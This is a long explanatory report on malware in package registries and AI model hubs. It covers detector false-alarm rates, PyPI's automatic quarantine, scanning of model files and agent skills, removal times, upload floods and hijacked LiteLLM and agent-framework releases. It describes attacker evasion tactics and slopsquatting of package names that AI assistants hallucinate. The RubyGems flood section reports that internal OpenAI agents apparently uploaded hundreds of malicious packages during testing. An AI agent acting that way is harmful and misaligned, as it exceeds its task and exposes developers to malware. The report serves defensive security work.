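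When Montaruli and colleagues measured the detector at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of uploads, about one alert in five was correct. If the detector had found only the same 2.48 malicious packages a day at that setting, there would have been about 25 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in eleven would have been correct. The measured share is higher because a looser setting also catches more malware.

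| Maximum false-positive rate | False alarms per day | Malicious packages found per day | Malicious packages missed, out of 216 | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 139 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 124 | 53% |
| 1% | 21 | 4.9 | 36 | 19% |
| 10% | 247 | 5.3 | 20 | 2% |

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. PyPI's administrators told earlier researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts, at roughly a minute per alert. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that their 0.1% setting fits within this limit, since the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But reviewers also have to open the correct alerts, and reviewing all the alerts would take about 33 minutes a week.

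The choice of setting depends on staffing as much as on the technology. At the 1% setting, the weekly review would take about three hours, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. It seems worthwhile for a paid reviewer, because the detector would find nearly twice as much malware as at 0.1%.

A company that checks only the packages it uses can tolerate a much more sensitive detector. Montaruli and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company depended on. At the 10% setting, which would overwhelm PyPI's administrators with alerts, the company would have had 46 false alarms in 37 days. Outside firms may therefore suspect a package well before a registry's own scanner flags it.

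Because malware is rare, published accuracy figures are also hard to apply to a live registry. Almost half the packages in the npm comparison were malicious. If 95% of a tool's alerts were correct there, only about 5% would be correct where malware is as rare as in the PyPI sample, assuming the same error rates. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the harmless packages in the comparison were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms. But detectors often catch less malware in live use. An earlier version of Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught about 95% of the malware in its test data at the 1% setting, and 69% on a live feed from PyPI.

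### Quarantine without an administrator

A registry can act when enough credible people report the same project, instead of acting on a scanner's score. In December 2024 PyPI proposed automatically quarantining a project after two reports from Observers, or after one from an Observer and one from any other user. The aim was to stop people from installing the project at night and on weekends, when administrators might be unavailable.

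Under this proposal, any number of reports from ordinary users would count as one, so a crowd of newly created accounts could not quarantine a project without an Observer's support. The rule would also have limited the effect of 13 sincere reports like those about LiteLLM, unless an Observer had sent at least one.

By spring 2026 PyPI was using a version of this system. Its trusted reporters add weight to a report, and enough weight triggers a quarantine without an administrator, as happened with the hijacked package telnyx. PyPI gave neither the weights nor the threshold in its account of the attack, so researchers can't tell from it how many more reports a suspicious project would need. PyPI promised to explain the system in a later post.

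Automatic quarantine gives people a reason to file false reports. Quarantining a popular library blocks all its versions, so a malicious report could interrupt work at thousands of companies, which a rival or an extortionist might want. PyPI's vetting of Observers makes this abuse harder, and administrators can reverse a mistake. ClawHub, which can also hide a skill while staff investigate, warns that people who abuse its reporting system may lose their accounts.

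Honest mistakes are probably the bigger worry. Requiring two reports helps only if the reporters checked the package separately. If two Observers each wrongly accuse 1% of harmless packages, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accuse about 1 in 10,000 harmless packages. If both forward alerts from the same scanner, the error rate stays at 1%. PyPI could reduce this risk by asking reporters which tool produced the alert.

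PyPI's experience with manual quarantine offers limited reassurance that false accusations are rare. By December 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and released only one, which had in fact broken PyPI's rules, so none had been released because the accusation was false. However, finding no such mistakes in 140 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. The 140 cases also exclude reports that administrators rejected before quarantining anything, so they don't show how often reporters are wrong. If an administrator wrongly deleted a project and its owner never complained, the deletion would look correct.

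### Judging a model

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository whenever the repository changes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. If a file looks unsafe, the site warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. This works well when an honest owner uploaded the file by accident, but an attacker will ignore the advice, so somebody still has to get Hugging Face's staff to act.

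The warnings can also be wrong. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the publisher of a model that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities complained that Hugging Face had marked it unsafe and asked how to dispute the label. A reply quoted Hugging Face's disclaimer that its check of pickle files is "not 100% foolproof" and that users must decide for themselves what is safe.

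Some flagged files contain attack code but come from researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes goober2, a model on Hugging Face that tried to open a reverse shell, a connection through which somebody elsewhere can control the machine. It contacted an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made it. Anyone who loaded the model would still have exposed their machine to a stranger, so a hub should remove such a file whatever its author intended. A hub has less reason to remove a file that only prints a message to prove that its code ran. A scanner that searches for forbidden functions may flag both kinds of file.

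One way to separate them is to load the model and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that does this in an isolated process. ModelShield identifies the file's format and prepares a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model. It then loads and runs the model while recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, contact a server or start another program.

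Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls, most of which come from the surrounding software. ModelShield therefore labels each call with the loading or running step that caused it, and tracks any other programs the model starts. It compares the resulting sequence with 195 attack patterns. If the model reads a private key, connects to an outside address and sends about as much data as it read, the sequence matches a pattern for stealing credentials, though opening the key does not trigger an alert by itself.

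Ali and Case tested ModelShield on a published collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files. PickleScan, a conventional scanner that Hugging Face uses, caught 79 and wrongly flagged 16 harmless files.

Most of ModelShield's 37 misses were reasonable. Twenty-three of the files ran without doing anything harmful. Sixteen of these only printed text, and others did things like create a file called YOUAREHACKED.txt. One file contained no attack, and four couldn't run properly as published. The remaining nine were real failures. Four targeted Windows, while the test machine ran Linux, and five needed software that the machine lacked. ModelShield caught those five after the researchers installed the software. On the first attempt, it had caught 47 of the 56 files that could do harm.

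The researchers then scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but describe only two as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, and the other collected and sent out information about the machine. They continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two that they call real-world malware. The number of models reported as malicious can therefore be many times larger than the number of serious attacks.

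Conventional scanners produced mostly false positives on the same material. On a subset of 10,000 models, four of them together flagged 565, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, or about one in 70. ModelShield found five of the eight. It missed two that crashed before their malicious code ran and one that read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it.

Ali and Case recommend using both methods. A hub could run the quick scanners on everything and ModelShield on whatever they flag. ModelShield takes 17.8 seconds per model on average, so one machine could check the 565 flagged models in less than three hours. Staff could then look first at the models that visibly did something harmful. The others could still be malicious, because malicious code may stay inactive during a test, for example if it needs a particular input. ModelShield can also catch some files designed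 to evade conventional scanners, because it monitors what the code does when it runs.

### Judging a skill

An agent skill may contain no code, so a reviewer often has to judge instructions written in English. An instruction to copy a project folder to an outside server could be part of a backup service or a theft, depending on what the user has agreed to. Someone reporting such a skill should quote the instruction and explain how it conflicts with the skill's description.

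Reviewers can't treat every powerful instruction as suspicious, because most skills have one. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of ClawHub's skills for signs of privileged abilities, such as running commands, using the network or reading credentials, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. Stars and comments from other users provide little help in sorting good skills from bad ones, because 78% of the listings had neither.

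ClawHub's three scanners often give conflicting results. One searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, another uses a language model, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines results from about 70 antivirus engines and similar sources. Xiong and Zhang found 61,990 skills for which all three had given a definite result by June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446, so the results conflicted for 23,702 skills, or 38% of the total.

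Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*, using data from ClawHub's own checks. Their three scanners included SkillSpector, an Nvidia tool that analyses a skill's instructions and the access it requests. ClawHub's automated review judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14. However, SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that the review considered merely suspicious.

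These results fit the tools' purposes, since VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions. The results don't show which scanner is more accurate. A language model produced ClawHub's verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so the verdicts aren't an independent check on the scanners.

Xiong and Zhang checked the scanners against a small independent review. Two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and, after settling their disagreements, decided that 69 needed attention. After weighting the sample to represent the 276 skills it was drawn from, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the pattern-based scanner had caught 22% of the skills needing attention, VirusTotal 25% and the language model 61%. The reviewers would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had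 flagged.

In that study, a flag meant that a person should review the skill, a much lower bar than calling it malicious. The 276 skills were the ones whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of ClawHub. Even so, neither of the obvious rules for automatic removal looks workable. Removing every skill that any scanner flagged would take down 39% of the 61,990, many of them probably harmless. Removing only those that all three flagged would leave up most of the skills that VirusTotal or the language model called malicious outright, if the scanners' flags overlap as rarely on those skills as they do elsewhere.

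## How long malicious packages stay on npm and PyPI

Published figures for how long malicious packages stay available range from under an hour to about seven months. Registries have probably become faster at removing them, but much of the range exists because the figures measure different things.

### What a removal figure measures

The reported time depends most on which interval is measured. For the invented package tensor-tidy, a registry that publishes response times would record one hour. A researcher who measures from upload to containment would record 50 hours, and one who relies on public advisories would record 80, because the advisory came out on Thursday afternoon.

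The choice of average matters nearly as much, because a few packages stay up for years. Suppose nine malicious packages disappear after one day and the tenth disappears after 1,000 days. The median is one day, the mean is about 101 days, and the registry can truthfully say that 90% were gone within a day.

Figures may also count reports, packages or downloads. Several people can report the same package, and a large campaign can dominate the statistics. PyPI says it received about 1,400 reports in the first months of its structured reporting system, and that roughly 1,000 of them concerned two campaigns. If administrators had resolved those the same day and taken a week over the rest, they could still have said that they resolved about 70% of reports in less than a day.

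Download counts don't measure how long a malicious package stayed available, and they are a poor guide to the number of victims. Datadog Security Labs counted at least 2,240 downloads of the packages in one npm campaign but thought that automated scrapers accounted for many of them. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that another malicious package had millions of downloads before its removal, but the total alone isn't enough to tell how many people ran the hidden code.

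Some malicious packages disappear quickly because the attacker, not the registry, removes them. Xygeni's *Malicious Code Digest 82* describes a cluster of 20 malicious npm package names, 19 of which the attacker unpublished within hours of their detection. The attacker republished one of them from another account the next day. A study that compared upload and disappearance times would count these as 19 fast removals by npm.

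Datasets omit malware that nobody has found, which makes recent years look better than they were. A package uploaded in 2026 that stays hidden for three years will not enter the statistics until 2029. In October 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported on eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. If nobody had identified the oldest package before that report, a 2025 study of 2023 uploads would have missed it.

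### The early studies

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages published between November 2015 and November 2019 on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language. On average, 209 days passed between a package's upload and a public advisory about it. The median was 67 days.

A minority of very long cases raised the mean. The longest lasted 1,216 days, after an attacker took over an abandoned npm package called rpc-websocket. The shortest was minus one day, because the package included a library already publicly known to be infected.

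Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could analyse only the 174 whose code they could still obtain, mostly from old mirrors and archives. They recovered 29% of the npm packages, 64% of the PyPI packages and 90% of those from RubyGems. Packages that disappeared quickly were less likely to be archived, so the sample probably leans towards long-lived ones. It also contains far fewer than 174 independent cases, because 157 of the packages belonged to 21 clusters with shared code or dependencies.

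In one of those clusters, nearly all of the exposure time passed before anyone reported the packages. An attacker uploaded jeilyfish, a package that fetched a script for stealing encryption keys, to PyPI on 11 December 2018. On 29 November 2019 a second package appeared that contained no malicious code but depended on the first. Somebody reported the pair on 12 December, and PyPI deleted them the same day. The exposure time for jeilyfish was 366 days.

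For *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) scanned more than a million packages and reported 339 malicious ones that were new to the registries. The registries removed 278 of them, or 82%. PyPI removed all 7 and RubyGems removed 252 of 291, but npm removed only 19 of 41.

npm didn't necessarily ignore the other 22 reports. One of the remaining packages, rsa-compat, had more than 100,000 downloads and collected details of each user's operating system and JavaScript software. npm was still investigating it because npm had no policy that separated tracking users from stealing their data. Around three quarters of the information-stealing packages in the study took less sensitive data, such as usernames and IP addresses, so similar doubts may have delayed other removals.

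Duan and colleagues also combined their discoveries with 312 packages that others had reported. A fifth of the combined set had lasted more than 400 days and collected more than 1,000 downloads. None of the three registries claimed at the time to scan or review uploads, so they depended on outsiders to notice malware. Popular packages tended to last fewer days, possibly because more users could notice a problem. Hijacked releases of popular packages fit that pattern, lasting a median of only 3.1 hours.

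The third early study, *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), examined the download records of 861 malicious PyPI packages. It counted a package as discovered on the date an open database recorded the discovery. For 622 packages, or 72%, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from release to discovery. In 40% of cases, downloads continued for more than two months after discovery.

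Guo and colleagues ended the period at a package's last download, not at its removal from PyPI. One person fetching an old copy for research can therefore extend the period, as can mirrors that keep deleted packages. The result shows that people kept downloading these files after they were discovered, but it is weak evidence of how fast PyPI acted and does not establish that PyPI left most known malware online for months.

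| Study | Packages | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 on npm, PyPI and RubyGems | Upload | Public advisory | Mean 209 days, median 67 |
| Duan and colleagues | 339 on npm, PyPI and RubyGems | Report to the registry | None: the result is a share removed | 278 removed |
| Guo and colleagues | 861 on PyPI | Discovery | Last recorded download | Longer than the time before discovery for 72% |

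The studies therefore can't show a trend. Comparing the 209 days with a recent response time of a few hours doesn't measure a registry's progress either, because most of the 209 days may have passed before anyone reported the packages to the registry.

### PyPI's response times

For PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report*, an administrator analysed 1,303 email threads that had reached the security address by mid-August 2023. Reports still arrived by email then, and four administrators shared the address. Most responses took less than about eight hours, and nearly all took no more than a few days.

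These times are estimates. The administrator measured the gap between the first and last messages in each thread, so a reporter's late thank-you note would have made a quick removal look slow. He also excluded threads with more than four messages, as well as seven response times of over 14 days. This was reasonable for finding out how long an ordinary report took, but long discussions and forgotten reports are the cases most likely to leave malware online, so the analysis can't show how bad the worst delays were.

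PyPI then moved the reports into a shared inbox, where administrators could assign and close them. In the last two weeks of the old system, 68% of 59 conversations ended within an hour and 10% took more than 12 hours. Of the first 31 conversations in the new inbox, 80% ended within an hour and none took more than 12 hours. But the share that ended within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%. The samples are small, so the comparison mainly suggests that the inbox helped administrators stop losing track of reports.

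In the year to August 2024, PyPI resolved more than 90% of issues within 24 hours. Its charts for 2024 divide each removed project's time online into the periods before and after it was reported. Both periods appeared to be getting shorter, with total time online falling from months and days to hours and minutes.

That trend may be misleading. The charts leave out nights and weekends, when PyPI had no team on duty, so they show its response only under the best conditions. How long malware goes unreported also depends on where researchers look. Only 76 people or organisations had filed reports, and three of them had each filed more than 200. If those three switched from searching old packages to scanning new uploads, the average age of reported malware would fall even if old malware remained undiscovered.

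PyPI (2025) said it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and it mentioned no exclusions. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, though a few complex cases took up to four days. If the total was 2,000, about 680 reports took more than four hours. About 160 of those took more than a day, which is roughly three a week.

PyPI calls this significant progress. The share handled within a day was already above 90% the year before and has hardly changed, so any large improvement must have been in cases resolved within 24 hours or in the slowest ones. The four-day maximum is an improvement on 2023, when some threads ran for more than two weeks.

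All the headline percentages measure response time after a report, not how long the malware had gone unnoticed before it. The package that stole Amazon credentials for more than three years could have counted as a success if PyPI had removed it within four hours of the report. The figures also cover reports rather than confirmed malicious packages, so quickly rejecting a mistaken report would presumably count as "handled".

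PyPI published the 2025 figures at the end of the year, so equivalent figures for 2026 would not be due until late December. New projects on PyPI rose from about 360 a day in 2025, or a little over 130,000 for the year, to 700 to 800 a day in 2026. Automatic quarantine may have offset some of the extra work.

Removal rates for packages reported by outside researchers support the view that PyPI acts on most good reports. PyPI removed 109 of the 113 malicious packages that the *MalGuard* researchers reported after their scan in the winter of 2024–25. Like the earlier figure of seven out of seven, this rate doesn't show how quickly PyPI removed the packages.

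### npm's record

GitHub doesn't seem to publish comparable response times for npm. Researchers' accounts of individual campaigns give some dates, but these campaigns are not a representative sample, because a company is more likely to write about a large or persistent attack than about a package that npm removed after ten minutes.

Datadog Security Labs first detected the campaign with at least 2,240 downloads when its oldest package was only a few days old. The packages stayed on npm for about two weeks before npm removed them and banned the two accounts that had published them, so most of the exposure seems to have come after Datadog noticed the campaign. It is impossible to tell how much of the delay was npm's without knowing when Datadog reported the packages.

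More often, researchers record which packages are still available on the day they publish. *Contagious Interview Campaign Escalates With 67 Malicious npm Packages* (Boychenko, 2025), a report from the security company Socket, describes a North Korean campaign. Of the 67 packages, 27 were still available when the report was published, and Socket had asked npm to remove them. This figure doesn't measure how long npm took to respond, because npm might have removed the packages an hour later or a month later.

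The same is true of PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 npm packages that began in August 2025. About 80 were still available when Koi Security disclosed the campaign, according to Particle News' *phantomraven campaign exploits npm with 126 credential stealing packages*. During installation, the packages made npm fetch code from the attacker's server instead of listing it as an ordinary dependency. A scanner that examined only the files on npm would have missed that code, which may explain why the packages had more than 86,000 downloads before the disclosure.

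Advisories can lag too. The eight packages that attackers had published since August 2023 had about 40,000 downloads, and eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that advisories didn't cover all the threats. A study that finds its cases through advisories would miss any package without one, however long it had been online.

These cases show that malicious packages can still remain on npm for weeks, and some perhaps for years. They can't show how long packages typically remain, or whether npm is slower than PyPI. Establishing that would require GitHub to publish when it received each report and when it acted to contain the package.

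### Nights, staffing and disputed reports

Some reports wait because they reach PyPI while its administrators are asleep, and PyPI acknowledges that it responds more slowly on weekends and holidays. In 2024, one report that might have taken a minute to review waited about 6,000 minutes, or just over four days, during the US Independence Day weekend.

An attacker can take advantage of gaps in administrator coverage by uploading on a Friday night. More administrators in other time zones would help. Automatic quarantine also helps if enough trusted reporters are awake to trigger it.

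Small teams also overlook reports. PyPI's administrators suspected that some of the very long response times in the email data came from messages they had missed the first time.

Registries take longer to act on disputed reports, and they have better reasons for the delay. With rsa-compat, the facts seem to have been clear, but npm lacked a rule for judging them. In other cases the accusation may be wrong. OSV's *MAL-2026-4628* (2026), an entry in a public database of advisories, labelled the npm package open-agents-ai malicious on 19 May 2026. An Amazon scanner had found that the package ran scripts during installation, started other programs and read information about the user. OSV withdrew the label a week later. A registry that had deleted the package immediately on the scanner's evidence might have had to restore it.

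A registry with a very low maximum response time may be accepting or rejecting doubtful reports too quickly. It would be more useful to know how soon the registry quarantines a suspicious package and how long it then takes to reach a final decision.

### Floods of uploads

Attackers can also publish more packages than a registry's staff can comfortably review. These mass uploads make PyPI's yearly removal counts rise and fall sharply. Administrators removed 65 projects in 2019 and about 500 in 2020, then about 27,000 in 2021 and 12,000 in 2022, according to PyPI. Most of the 2021 removals involved dependency confusion, in which someone publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one and hopes the company's software installs it instead. The totals for some years also include spam, so they are a poor measure of danger.

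In August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, which eventually tracked 788. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, dates the wave to 4–6 August. The packages downloaded malware that gave the attacker remote access to Windows, Mac and Linux machines.

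Other companies' totals differ partly because they count different things. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 865 artifacts but 789 unique packages, almost the same as OpenSourceMalware's number. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 "components".

OpenSourceMalware suggested that the names were examples of slopsquatting. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. That would make AI users the targets, but OpenSourceMalware also said the names might be randomly generated misspellings, and it didn't report a case of an assistant recommending one. Dependency confusion is another possibility. The Hacker News (2026) linked the flood to an earlier suspected dependency confusion campaign that had put more than 250 packages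 on npm. The August packages' high version numbers, around 35, would also fit, because an installer that finds a private and a public package with the same name may choose the higher version.

Hundreds of malicious packages appeared on npm after it had announced that, from July, it would scan uploads before publication. Either the scan missed them or npm wasn't yet applying it to all uploads. npm 12's block on install scripts didn't solve the problem either, because the malware didn't depend on them.

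The attacker made the clean-up harder by creating many accounts and publishing only a few packages from each, so banning one account removed little of the campaign. The code also varied slightly between packages, which could defeat a scanner looking for exact copies. Sonatype points out that npm might have to identify and review each package and account separately while more arrived. At one minute per package, reviewing 789 packages would take one person about 13 hours.

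It is unclear how fast npm removed them all, but at least some were detected quickly. OSV's *MAL-2026-11535* (2026) shows that Amazon's scanner had flagged one of the packages, bigops-backend, by 22:08 UTC on 4 August, before OpenSourceMalware's report on the same package, which Sonatype dates to 5 August.

OSV's *MAL-2026-12149* (2026) records that a GitHub malware advisory for another package, bigops-auth, arrived at 00:58 UTC on 6 August. npm's policy is to remove a package before issuing an advisory, so npm had probably removed bigops-auth by then. If so, and if the wave began on 4 August, the package was available for at most just over two days.

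Other packages took longer to enter the database. OSV's entry for bigops-security, *MAL-2026-13525* (2026), dates from midday on 7 August. Socket recorded no activity in the campaign after 5 August, so the package was probably uploaded by then. The entry doesn't show whether npm had already removed it.

RubyGems had faced a similar flood in May, and its clean-up is easier to date. Hundreds of packages appeared on Monday 11 May and more on Tuesday, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) reported that by Wednesday 13 May RubyGems had stopped the attack, removed the accounts responsible and yanked more than 500 packages. Yanking a package prevents installation on RubyGems, but not always on PyPI.

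Most of the malicious RubyGems packages probably lasted no more than about two days. Suspending registrations helped because the attack relied on newly created accounts. RubyGems also planned tighter limits on account creation, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* (2026).

In September, a group of AI researchers said they believed internal OpenAI agents had written the packages. The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident but said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information.

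People closer to the clean-up had also disagreed about what the packages were. Maciej Mensfeld of the security company Mend.io said that some contained exploits, while Marty Haught, a board member of the organisation behind RubyGems, called the episode a spam campaign. RubyGems had to find and remove the packages before it knew who had made them or why.

Floods of junk packages that do little obvious harm can stay up much longer. OffSeq's *Over 67,000 Fake npm Packages Flood Registry in Worm-Like Spam Attack* describes a campaign that began in early 2024 and added tens of thousands of junk packages to npm. The security company Endor Labs found that they had stayed on the registry for almost two years. Including them in an average removal time for malicious packages would make npm look very slow, although a junk package that nobody installs is much less urgent to remove than a password stealer.

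## Hijacked releases of popular packages, and what a waiting period prevents

An attacker who hijacks a popular package doesn't need to trick anyone into installing it, because build systems already install it every minute. Registries usually remove hijacked releases within hours, but a release can still do more harm in that time than some junk packages did in two years on npm.

### Three attacks on AI developers' packages

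In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM and, in the same campaign, of telnyx, a package for a communications service. Both projects ran Trivy, a security scanner, in their automated workflows. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) traces the compromise to the projects' referring to Trivy by a label that somebody could later point at different code, instead of by an exact version. When attackers compromised Trivy, the projects' PyPI publishing tokens leaked. The malicious releases collected credentials from the machines that installed them. Those credentials can include other maintainers' publishing tokens, so one hijack can lead to the next.

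On 17 November 2026 somebody hijacked agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, dates the first malicious version to 20:35 UTC and the second to 21:08. Both were gone from PyPI by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts their removal at roughly 21:20, which would mean the first version was available for about 45 minutes and the second for about 12.

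| | LiteLLM | telnyx | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min | Unknown |
| First report to containment | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min | Unknown |
| Exposure time | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | About 45 min |

PyPI's software quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from trusted reporters, yet the response took 45 minutes longer than LiteLLM's. The most likely explanation is that the first report wasn't enough to trigger the quarantine, and somebody had to examine the package before sending another. The software may have acted within seconds of the report that met the threshold. This is a guess, because PyPI hasn't published the times of the later reports, but it fits how the system works. An automatic quarantine doesn't have to wait for an administrator, but it still has to wait for a second report.

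The automation's benefit also depends on how long telnyx would have stayed up without it, which a comparison with LiteLLM doesn't show. If no administrator was online, that could have been much longer than two hours.

Each version of the agent-framework malware placed a `.pth` file in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python processes such files every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used agent-framework. It searched mainly for credentials to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and also took Hugging Face tokens and any setting with OPENAI in its name. The second version also took tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, and used different file names, so a search for only the first version's files would have missed it.

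How the attacker got in is unclear. Microsoft's public repository had no release matching the first malicious version, and the upload lacked the usual source archive. Read infers that the attacker may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. Microsoft still hadn't explained the hijack by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*.

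### What a minute of exposure costs

The malicious LiteLLM versions received more than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes. If the rate was steady, at about 783 a minute, some 62,000 of them would have come in the 79 minutes before anyone reported the malware, and the other 57,000 while PyPI was responding.

If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM 12 minutes after the first report instead of 72, it would have prevented about 47,000 downloads. Even an instant response would not have prevented the 62,000 downloads that came before the report. If the first report had come ten minutes after the upload and the quarantine 12 minutes after that, the total would have been about 17,000.

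The download rate was probably not quite as steady as assumed here. Mirrors and security scanners fetch new releases soon after they appear, so there may have been more downloads in the first minutes than in the last. In that case, a faster response would have prevented fewer downloads than calculated, though many of the early ones would have been harmless.

LiteLLM normally receives 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions were installed at a little under half that rate, so PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs took the newest version. The rest were presumably set to use a particular older one. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, keeps the project on the older version as long as nobody updates the file during the attack.

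The agent-framework attack probably led to far fewer downloads than the LiteLLM attack. At 190,000 downloads a month, the package averages 4.4 a minute, or roughly 200 in 45 minutes. If only about half of those were of the newest version, as with LiteLLM, the total would be about 100. A minute of exposure for LiteLLM produced about as many downloads as six hours would for agent-framework. A registry deciding which report to open first should consider the package's popularity as well as the strength of the evidence.

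The number of downloads can overstate or understate the harm. A build system may download the same package dozens of times a day, and some of those builds run on temporary machines with nothing worth stealing. But a single download can go into a software image that a company copies to hundreds of servers.

There is a better measure for agent-framework because the malware sent everything it stole to one address at webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests. Read found that the service had captured at most 50 requests. The malware ran whenever Python started, so several requests could have come from one machine, and the number of machines may be well below 50. That is a small number for an official Microsoft package, but each request could have contained working credentials for a company's cloud systems.

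### How long hijacked releases last

The three attacks each lasted less than four hours, which seems to be typical. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm and two, including the LiteLLM and telnyx campaign, were on PyPI. They involved 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days.

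This suggests a simple defence: installers can refuse any release less than a day old, since the registry will usually have removed a hijacked release by then. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The remaining release has no known removal time, so the seven-day cooldown might have kept it out too. Every known removal time was under three days, so a three-day cooldown would have kept out the same 40.

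The way he chose the incidents limits what we can conclude from these numbers. He included an incident only if a public advisory or post-mortem named the malicious versions and blamed stolen credentials or tokens. This rules out undiscovered hijacks and probably badly documented ones too, so the sample leans towards well-documented attacks on well-known packages.

The sample also leaves out attacks that corrupt a project's build process so that the project publishes the malware itself. The first wave of the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an AI vision library, worked this way, so the sample includes only two later releases, which the attacker uploaded with a token. The 41 releases are not independent, since seventeen come from two incidents. Santos-Grueiro included only one or two packages from each campaign that hit many.

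Many of the removal times are also approximate. Seventeen are exact, 20 are upper bounds and three are inferred. The upper bounds make the cooldown look slightly less effective than it was, since some of those releases may have been removed sooner.

A larger but cruder count in the same study helps correct for the choice of famous cases. It covers 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages with advisories between April 2023 and September 2026. The advisory came within a day of publication for 76% of them and within a week for 83%. Advisories often follow removal, so a cooldown of either length would probably have stopped a larger share. Still, about 700 versions had no advisory after a week, so 40 out of 41 looks optimistic as a forecast.

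In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub reached a similar conclusion from 21 widely reported incidents. They include axios and ua-parser-js, which are also among Santos-Grueiro's 12, so the review is only partly independent evidence.

Instead of waiting, an installer can check a release's proof of origin. pnpm, an alternative installer for packages on the npm registry, has an optional check that refuses a release with weaker proof than earlier releases had. For example, if a project's past releases carry a signed record of the workflow that built them and a new one doesn't, somebody may have uploaded it with a stolen token.

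Santos-Grueiro found that this check would have flagged 17 of the 41 releases, including all five that outlasted a one-day cooldown. However, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the check by adding evidence themselves. The check also stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 out of 1,000 popular packages, mostly because one maintainer had uploaded a security fix by hand. A cooldown doesn't depend on who published a release or how, so it is harder to bypass by adding such evidence.

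### How a cooldown works

When a developer asks for a package without specifying an exact version, the installer normally picks the newest compatible version on the registry. With a cooldown, the installer first ignores any versions published too recently.

At 20:40 UTC on 17 November, the registry offered both the genuine agent-framework 1.26.0, which was five days old, and the malicious 1.26.1, which was five minutes old. If a developer had asked for version 1.26 or later at that moment, the installer would have chosen 1.26.1 without a cooldown and 1.26.0 with a three-day cooldown.

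A seven-day cooldown would have ruled out both. When no release that fits is old enough, a strict cooldown stops with an error, while a loose one accepts a younger release, which could let the malicious version in. An entirely new package has no older version to fall back on, so a loose cooldown does little against the throwaway packages that make up most malware on the registries.

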